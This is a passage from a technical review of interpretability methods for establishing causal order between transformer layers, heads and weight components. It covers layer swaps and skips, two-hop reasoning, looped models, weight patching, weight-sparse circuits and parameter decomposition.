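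The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly included longer paths contribute. Elhage and colleagues used this to check whether the many virtual attention heads in their two-layer model mattered in aggregate, even if none did individually. The combined effect was small, so they concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, should be studied first.

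The method tests only V-composition, so this result does not show that the second layer works independently of the first. In step 3, an induction head still attends to the right token because the saved attention pattern already includes the previous-token head's effect on its keys. The behaviour takes two dependent steps even though the path to the output passes through only one head. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition. The method also can't separate paths through MLPs exactly.

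### Skipping, swapping and parallelising layers

Experiments on deeper models usually intervene on whole layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports deleting layers one at a time without retraining. Deleting the first layer seriously damaged the model, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

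Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, which Lad and colleagues took as evidence that some operations can run in either order. They suggested that residual connections lead training to form many shallow subnetworks whose contributions add up. Self-repair could also explain why deletion does little harm.

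Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle layers of Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). From least to most damaging, the changes were running the middle layers in random order, reversing them, running them all in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, skipping them, and replacing each one with a copy of the central layer. The middle layers therefore do different things, although many of their contributions survive a change of order.

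Layer order mattered more for some tasks than others. Under most of the changes, performance fell fastest on arithmetic word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and abstract reasoning, and held up better on commonsense tasks. When layers ran in parallel, Llama2's performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output of the parallel layers back through them several times. This helped, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. One explanation is that each repeat restores one more step of dependence, since a layer can read what the others wrote in the previous round. Another is that averaging M layers divides each layer's addition to the stream by M, and M repeats would restore the total. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

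Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how later layers respond when an earlier one is missing. They skipped layer s and calculated, for each later layer l,

C(s, l) = ‖Δ_l − Δ′_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖,

where Δ_l is what layer l adds to the stream in the intact model and Δ′_l is what it adds after the skip. They took the maximum over tokens and prompts, because a model may use some layers only rarely. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K examples, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added. Those layers mattered about as much for the output as the earlier ones, so they seem to make important contributions that depend little on each other.

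Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. They also subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread. This exposed a few strong links between layers, some far apart, as an induction circuit would produce. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar interventions to Qwen3-8B-Base and several other models. In its Llama experiments, later layers reuse the outputs of intermediate layers.

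How much order matters also depends on the architecture. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with ten designs, including the standard one (Pre-LN) and two with different residual connections, HC and Full AttnRes. HC keeps several residual streams and mixes them. In Full AttnRes, each layer reads a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. The table covers the last three quarters of the 32-layer models.

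| Design | Layer pairs with C above 0.45 | Layer pairs whose swap changes the loss by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% | about 8% |
| HC | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 16% | 46% |

How well Llama or GPT-2 tolerates swaps is therefore a poor guide to models with other residual designs. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that recent large models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, are adopting related designs. These designs also make weights harder to interpret. In Full AttnRes, the strength of each route between layers changes from token to token, so the product of a writing matrix and a reading matrix no longer gives the full connection.

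### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a model uses later layers for problems with more steps, as it might if it solved the steps in succession within one forward pass. They used a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of steps in factual questions from the MQuAKE dataset, or with difficulty in the MATH dataset.

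Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. This layer was at a similar fraction of the total depth across model sizes, and it was not consistently later on harder tasks. It was also no later in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

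The measures are rough, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they are unstable. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, their three measures put the transition at 73%, 91% and 94% of the depth. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one measure put it at 7% on GSM8K and 89% on a harder mathematics test. The depth score has a different weakness. It is an average, so it can stay constant while the chain gets longer. For example, three dependent steps in layers 10, 20 and 30 have the same average as two in layers 15 and 25.

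Some studies disagree about how flexibly models use their layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers are enough for easy predictions such as function words, while later layers handle factual recall and reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generation in pruning experiments, though the results depended strongly on the metric and model. Neither result shows that later layers depend on one another.

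Loss on ordinary text also suggests that long chains are rare. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers do not build increasingly abstract representations on top of one another, and that the part of the loss limited by depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. These findings describe the typical layer on typical text, so a few circuits could still need a strict order.

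### Why a harmless swap can hide a sequence

Swapping two neighbouring layers reverses the order of only those two. The names circuit in GPT-2 small contains a chain of attention heads, 4.11, 6.9, 8.6 and 10.0, that runs from a previous-token head to a name mover. No two of these heads are in neighbouring layers, so no such swap changes their order. Randomly reordering the layers is a much harder test, because it keeps the four heads in order only one time in 24.

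Averages can also hide sequential dependence between layers. If a swap changes the output distribution by 5 nats on one token in 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean change is only 0.005 nats. Garcia (2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 Medium in *No Free Swap*, although the intervention copied one layer over another instead of swapping them. For layers 4 and 6, the mean divergence over 100 prompts was 0.042, but the maximum was 1.00. A model that seems to tolerate a change on average may still fail on the prompts that matter for a particular circuit.

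Garcia also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, swapping neighbouring layers changed the output less than copying did for all 31 pairs. Swapping layers 25 and 26 produced a divergence of only 0.001. Garcia infers that when two layers tolerate a swap, each contributes almost independently of the other's output.

Swapping two layers can leave the output unchanged even when the later layer depends on the earlier one. Suppose the stream is a single number, one layer doubles it, and the next triples it. The result is six times the input in either order, but the second layer depends on the first because it adds four times the original input when the first layer runs and only twice the input when it does not. A harmless swap shows that the two orders give similar outputs. This can happen because neither layer uses the other's result, or because each layer, when it runs second, uses the other's result with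 a similar effect on the output.

Like a whole-matrix composition score, C can miss a narrow connection. Suppose a layer's 64 heads add vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and skipping an earlier layer completely removes one of these vectors. C is then the square root of 1/64, or 0.125, well below the 0.45 threshold in *DepthBench*. If that head were a name mover, the model could lose the behaviour the head supports, even though the layer as a whole seemed almost independent of the earlier one.

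As with heads, changing several layers together can reveal effects that changing them one at a time does not. When Garcia removed layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 22.3%, while the increases from removing each layer separately added up to 17%. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in its text over several passes. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the skipped layers were spread out, but only 40% when they could be consecutive. The extra damage shows that the layers interact, but it could arise because the layers are redundant or because they work in sequence.

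If swapping two layers harms performance, that is also weak evidence that the later layer depends on the earlier one. Sun and colleagues found that the first and last layers use different representations from the middle ones, so moving them gives a layer input of a kind it never received in training. Researchers who use swaps should report the worst cases as well as the mean, and confirm any claimed dependence by path patching.

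### Two-hop questions

Some questions seem to need two steps in a fixed order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity, and the question does not name him. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and then answer the question in later ones. Because the second step starts late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact it needs.

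A model can therefore store both facts and still fail to combine them. If the component that stores facts about spouses comes before the one that produces the bridge, the model needs another copy of the spouse fact in a later layer, no matter how well the two components' weights match.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer directly into next-token predictions, to locate the transition between the steps. In the model it studies, the bridge is prominent by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. After that layer, the final answer becomes more likely at the token for the second relation. The logit lens shows when each result becomes readable, but not whether the second step uses the first step's result.

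*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides causal evidence. It uses questions that refer to a country by a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, and replaces the stream at the description's last token with the model's own representation of the right country. In Qwen2.5, the second step begins to read the bridge country in the middle layers, and inserting it after that point is too late. The model keeps reading it until about layer 24 of 28, since blocking attention to it only from there on leaves the answers intact.

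This is compatible with what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama. Information written in the second half of the layers hardly reaches later tokens, but the second-half layers at those tokens can still read what earlier layers wrote. A late layer may thus depend on an early one even if neighbouring late layers barely depend on each other.

The same work shows that changing the weights can leave the chain unchanged. After fine-tuning on a new fact, the model states the fact correctly, but the second step often still uses the old entity. At layer 24, the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after it. Repairing the bridge alone restored the two-step answers. In models trained to write the bridge in the form that the second step reads, putting the old entity back lowered the two-step score from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31. These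 interventions support a real sequence from the first fact through the bridge to the answer.

The two steps can also fail to connect when the timing is right. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) used patching to show that the bridge did not link the steps on unfamiliar combinations of facts. During training, the bridge appeared as an output of the first step and as an input to the second, and nothing required the model to treat the two forms as the same. Adding examples in which the model maps the bridge entity to itself restored the connection. The weights that write John Lennon can use a different direction for him than the weights that read him.

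Many models may not perform the sequence of steps at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires following one such link. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no 8-billion-parameter model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Before claiming a causal order for two steps, a researcher should check that the model answers well above chance and does not reach the answer by a shortcut.

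### One set of weights in several places

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. A head in layer 8 can then influence one in layer 5 on the next pass, so layer order no longer determines which of two heads can influence the other. If a model with GPT-2 small's 144 heads ran its layers twice, any head could read on the second pass what any head, including itself, wrote on the first. That gives 20,736 ordered pairs of heads, compared with 9,504 in a single pass.

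The weights are the same on every pass, so a composition score cannot show on which pass a link operates. To find out, researchers can unroll the loop and treat each head on each pass as a separate unit, such as head 5.5 on pass 2. Patching one pass at a time can then establish a causal order between these units. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that running the entire forward pass k times multiplies its serial depth by k. This raises the limit on causal depth, but a particular behaviour may need no more steps than before.

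Training determines whether a model can use the extra passes. Repeating the central layer of an ordinary model was the most damaging change that Sun and colleagues tested. Csordás and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, a model built to share its layers, on mathematics problems. MoEUT used more of its depth, and the amount seemed to depend more on the input. On one set of longer problems, MoEUT's accuracy was 36% when it was trained to predict both questions and answers, and 63% when it was trained to predict only the answers. The ordinary transformer's accuracy rose from 41% to 48% with the same change in training.

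In *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), even the sequence of layers within a pass is not fixed, because the model selects the order as it runs. It uses different orders for different strategies on sudoku and maze puzzles, and the researchers could impose a strategy by changing the order. Which of two layers is upstream therefore depends on the input, so anyone describing a weight hierarchy for such a model has to state which order they assume.

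Ordinary models also reuse their weights whenever they generate more than one token. The last layer's output determines the next token, which enters the first layer on the following pass. Head 8.6 can therefore affect head 5.5 one token later, although it cannot within a single pass. This effect reaches the lower layers only through the chosen token, because each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer stored for earlier tokens.

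A simple test is to change head 8.6 at one token but force the model to continue with the original next token. Head 5.5 must then stay the same at that next token. If it changes when the model generates the next token itself, with any sampling randomness held fixed, the influence went through the text. Anyone claiming that a late head is upstream of an early one should state how many generated tokens the influence spans.

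*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses the same route to separate total serial depth from opaque serial depth. To measure opaque depth, it treats successive passes as one large circuit but counts only the longest stretch of serial computation between points that people can interpret, such as generated tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning can complete a very long chain of computation while each stretch between tokens stays short. This may explain why Hu and colleagues found no deeper use of layers in models trained for long reasoning.

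Some models instead carry hidden states forward as "latent" reasoning steps, without converting them to text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested one such model, CODI, on tasks with up to 31 hops. On the longer tasks, only the last intermediate result appeared in the latent steps. When the experimenters corrupted the final input, restoring clean activations at the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, but restoring them in late layers at the answer token did recover it. The final input therefore reached the answer without passing through the latent steps, although those steps may still carry information from the earlier inputs.

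## Testing order by changing or constraining the weights

Most of the methods described so far multiply a trained model's weights together or overwrite its activations, without changing the weights. Researchers can also change the weights by editing a trained model, or constrain them by limiting which weights training may use. These interventions test what a set of weights does, which no matrix product can show, but they do not automatically reveal the order of the steps.

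### Transplanting weights between two models

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with a version further trained to follow instructions. (This is Chenghao Sun's group, not the one that reordered the layers of Llama2-7B.) The two models differ only in their weights. The researchers copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, keep the input fixed, and measure how much closer the base model's internal state gets to the tuned model's. They argue that activation patching cannot locate the weights behind an ability, because a head may matter only for passing on a signal that earlier weights produced.

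To measure the internal state, they use instructions that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. They run the tuned model with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream at one token position. This gives a direction v for each layer. They keep the layer where adding v to the base model best restores instruction following, and call it the anchor layer. This is layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B.

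Let F(M, x) be the similarity between v and the stream of model M at the anchor on input x. The score of component c is

E_w(c) = E[(F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)) / (F(tuned, x) − F(base, x))].

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component scores 0.2. The transplant includes all of an MLP neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of an attention head, because heads in the newer Llama models share their key and value weights.

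For comparison, Sun and colleagues copy a component's activation, rather than its weights, from the tuned model's run into the base model's run on the same input. They score the result the same way.

Exact weight patching is too slow for neurons. Testing them all in the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on three graphics cards, so the neuron rankings come from a gradient approximation that takes 28 seconds. Averaged over six instructions, its top-ranked components overlap with those from exact patching as follows:

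| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% |

In the two larger models, the approximation therefore misses about half of the most important neurons.

### Source, aggregation and execution

On the capital-letters instruction, the weight and activation rankings overlap little. Activation patching ranks heads in the middle layers and neurons near them highest, while weight patching ranks neurons in early layers highest. To explain this, Sun and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which early neurons are the source of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads aggregate and route it, and later components, mainly neurons, turn it into text.

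The evidence for the hierarchy comes from removing and restoring groups of components. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranks highest sharply reduces performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovers little. Removing the early neurons that weight patching ranks highest reduces performance further, and restoring them recovers much more. The heads also attend more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model. On this account, the heads carry a signal that the base model does not produce.

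A serial circuit would give this result, since a head cannot pass on a signal that never reaches it. A parallel circuit in which the behaviour needs both the heads and the neurons would also give it, even if the heads did not read from the neurons.

The transplant also puts heads at a disadvantage. A restored head keeps the base model's key and value weights, so it may attend to the wrong tokens or copy the wrong content. In some restoration tests, Sun and colleagues restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, but in Llama-3.2-3B a given percentage of neurons contains four times as many transplanted weights as the same percentage of heads.

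Tracing back from the heads gives more direct evidence for a link. For each of the 20 top heads, Sun and colleagues found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes should do most to supply the input the head needs. The overlap between these neurons and those found directly by weight patching averages about 0.35 in each model. Some of this agreement is built in, because both scores multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same anchor similarity. Randomly chosen neurons, which would hardly overlap at all, are therefore too weak a comparison.

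### What the hierarchy assumes

Part of the order comes from the choice of anchor. Sun and colleagues treat components before the anchor layer as possible suppliers of the signal and components after it as execution modules. Later layers cannot affect the stream at the anchor, so the anchor score could never identify a neuron in layer 20 of Llama-3.2-3B as a source. If steering had worked best at layer 12, a head in layer 15 of the same model would have counted as an execution module. Among components before the anchor, weight patching favours early neurons and activation patching favours later heads, a finding that doesn't follow from the choice of anchor.

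"Source" also has a narrow meaning here, because a component scores highly only if its weights differ between the two models. For example, suppose one component multiplies its input by a and a later one multiplies the result by b, so an input of 1 gives ab. The scores below measure how much of the change in output each transplant recovers.

| Base model | Tuned model | Score of the first component | Score of the second |
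|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 3, b = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 3 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The causal order is the same in all three tuned models because the second component reads from the first. The scores differ because training changed different weights. In the last row, each component works only with the other's new weights, so transplanting them one at a time recovers nothing. This may also matter in real models, since Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

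The evidence is also limited to the six instructions from the IFEval benchmark that gave Sun and colleagues a strong enough direction. The top components differed between instructions, and restoring the neurons found for one instruction usually helped that instruction most. The instructions shared a general division between neurons and heads rather than a fixed circuit.

The scores can be used to find weights that matter. Sun and colleagues merged models specialised in code, mathematics and instructions, using the scores to decide how much each model should contribute to each component. This gave the best average performance for three of the four combinations. A successful merge is evidence about where an ability is stored, but not about which component acts first.

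Weight patching shows which changed weights can produce an internal state on real inputs. To test the proposed order, an experimenter could transplant the early neurons into the base model while holding the middle-layer heads at their base activations. If the anchor direction no longer recovered, the neurons would have to act through those heads.

### Training with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary model, almost every component has some direct connection to almost every later one, and most of these connections do little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections during training by setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each step. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, and in the sparsest of these, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

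A zero weight is much better evidence against an influence than a low composition score is. If no chain of non-zero weights leads from one component to another, the first cannot affect the second, except through rescaling by layer normalisation. A chain of non-zero weights shows only that an influence is possible.

To find the connections a task uses, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. Their pruning method learns which nodes to keep, looking for the smallest set that still solves the task when every other node is fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as equally accurate circuits in a dense model with the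 same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An MLP in layer 0 writes one signal that marks the presence of a quote and another that marks its type. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has only two steps, although the head is ten layers above the MLP.

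Another circuit tracks whether a Python variable called "current" is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigns its value. A head in layer 6 matches the name against that copy and retrieves the type. The layer 6 head's keys depend on the layer 4 head's output, as an induction head's keys depend on the output of a previous-token head.

Gao and colleagues used a third circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict errors in the full model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If so, adding tokens should weaken the signal. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. As predicted, the full model often closed long nested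 lists with too few brackets. It also closed a flat list with too many when a preceding comment contained unmatched open brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. These tests are better evidence for the claimed sequence of steps than the pruned circuit's accuracy, because they used those steps to predict errors on new inputs.

Even in these models, one cannot always find the circuit from the weights alone. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses nine of them for the task. Gao and colleagues think one could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They expect this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections.

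*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A weight's role in one circuit therefore does not determine its place in another.

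Sparse training reduces the number of possible links, but it produces a different model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", maps that translate its activations to and from those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The two models evidently share a usable representation of the quote type, but this does not show that the dense model computes it in the same steps.

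### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits. But several checks showed that the pruned circuits did not match what the full models did.

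Drori's first check used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model continues a phrase such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, while a circuit with a similar loss on the real task had about 10. Nothing would have led the full model to develop a circuit for the nonsense task, so selecting the nodes must have created the behaviour.

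On the real task, a layer-1 head in the full model attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that compute this head's queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An order taken from this circuit would leave out every component that helps the head find the name.

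A node can also play different roles in the pruned and full models. In a circuit for choosing "him" or "her", one attention output at the end of the prompt indicated the gender of the first name when the model was pruned. In the full model, its value at that position did not depend on the first name.

Drori's clearest evidence comes from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because the pronoun has to match the first name. Pruning used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and giving the pronoun of the opposite gender. The second strategy always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must largely have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target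 loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts. These circuits put the wrong name upstream of the answer, even though they were accurate on the data used to find them.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori's results also do not refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Drori thinks using averages may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues also tested their descriptions of nodes by activation patching and, for the bracket circuit, predicted errors in the full model. They acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

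Layer normalisation helps pruned circuits reach the right answer through computations the full model doesn't use, because it amplifies what remains after pruning, much as it does after a head is removed. Freezing the scaling factors at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so freezing alone does not solve the problem. Anyone who infers an order from a pruned circuit should compare each node's activations in the pruned and full models, try several random starts, and test the circuit on prompts where rival circuits would give different answers.

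### Splitting weights into parts by ablation

In a comment under Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests why pruning can go wrong. In a large network, a search can remove nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes it by 3.

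Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts and uses a stricter test of which parts it needs. The largest demonstration comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire. Their method approximates each weight matrix as a sum of terms,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_c^T,

where each subcomponent c reads along the vector V_c and writes along U_c. Singular components have the same form, but these subcomponents need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. An extra term holds whatever the sum leaves out, so the full set always adds up to the original matrix.

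A second network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor m between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be scaled down by any amount or removed. Training penalises differences from the original model's outputs, both when the factors are random and when they are optimised to do as much damage as possible. Another penalty keeps the importance values low, so that the method marks few subcomponents as necessary. In the example with A and B, the method would have to mark both as important, because it could otherwise remove one and keep the other.

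Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use across its 24 matrices. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token. The table compares the loss on new text when the model runs on subcomponents without the extra term. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

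| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The selected subcomponents reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but a considerable gap remains. The labels are less reliable against deliberate attempts to break them. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging factors, the output's divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but they do not claim that the decomposition has the right amount of robustness.

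Other results suggest that the subcomponents reflect something in the model. When the researchers allowed up to four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, excluding very rare ones, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. With each method's usual training, the subcomponents also reproduced the model better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objectives, although parameter decomposition depended less on the choice of objective. The researchers also used the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

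The results on attention may matter most for questions of order. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. One pair of subcomponents helps several heads attend to recent tokens, including the previous one. When several heads share a step like this, ordering whole heads can split one step into several or merge unrelated steps.

### Products between subcomponents

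Bushnaq and colleagues also calculate how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact in each head. They multiply the subcomponents' U vectors, including the rotation for the distance between the two tokens, and scale by the lengths of their V vectors. This product does not determine whether the pair usually raises or lowers attention, so they also use data, taking the sign from the subcomponents' average activations on text.

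One can treat links between layers the same way, by multiplying the vector an earlier subcomponent writes along by the vector a later one reads along. These products can still contain interference, because training tests whether the model needs each subcomponent, not whether it needs each product between two of them. If a token requires both subcomponents for different reasons, both stay intact, along with any useless connection between them.

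Such connections are also hard to avoid because every subcomponent either reads from the residual stream or writes to it, so about 10,000 directions share 768 dimensions. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.036. If 100 active subcomponents each write a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, a later subcomponent reading along a unit vector will typically receive a total of about 0.36, positive or negative, even if none of the links has a function. Bushnaq and colleagues make the related point that, because of superposition, activations interact with more subcomponents than the output depends on.

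Parameter decomposition therefore helps identify which parts of the weights the model needs on a given token, and it can find parts that span multiple heads. It does not establish which of those parts depend on one another. Testing that still requires a path patch from the earlier subcomponent to the later one.
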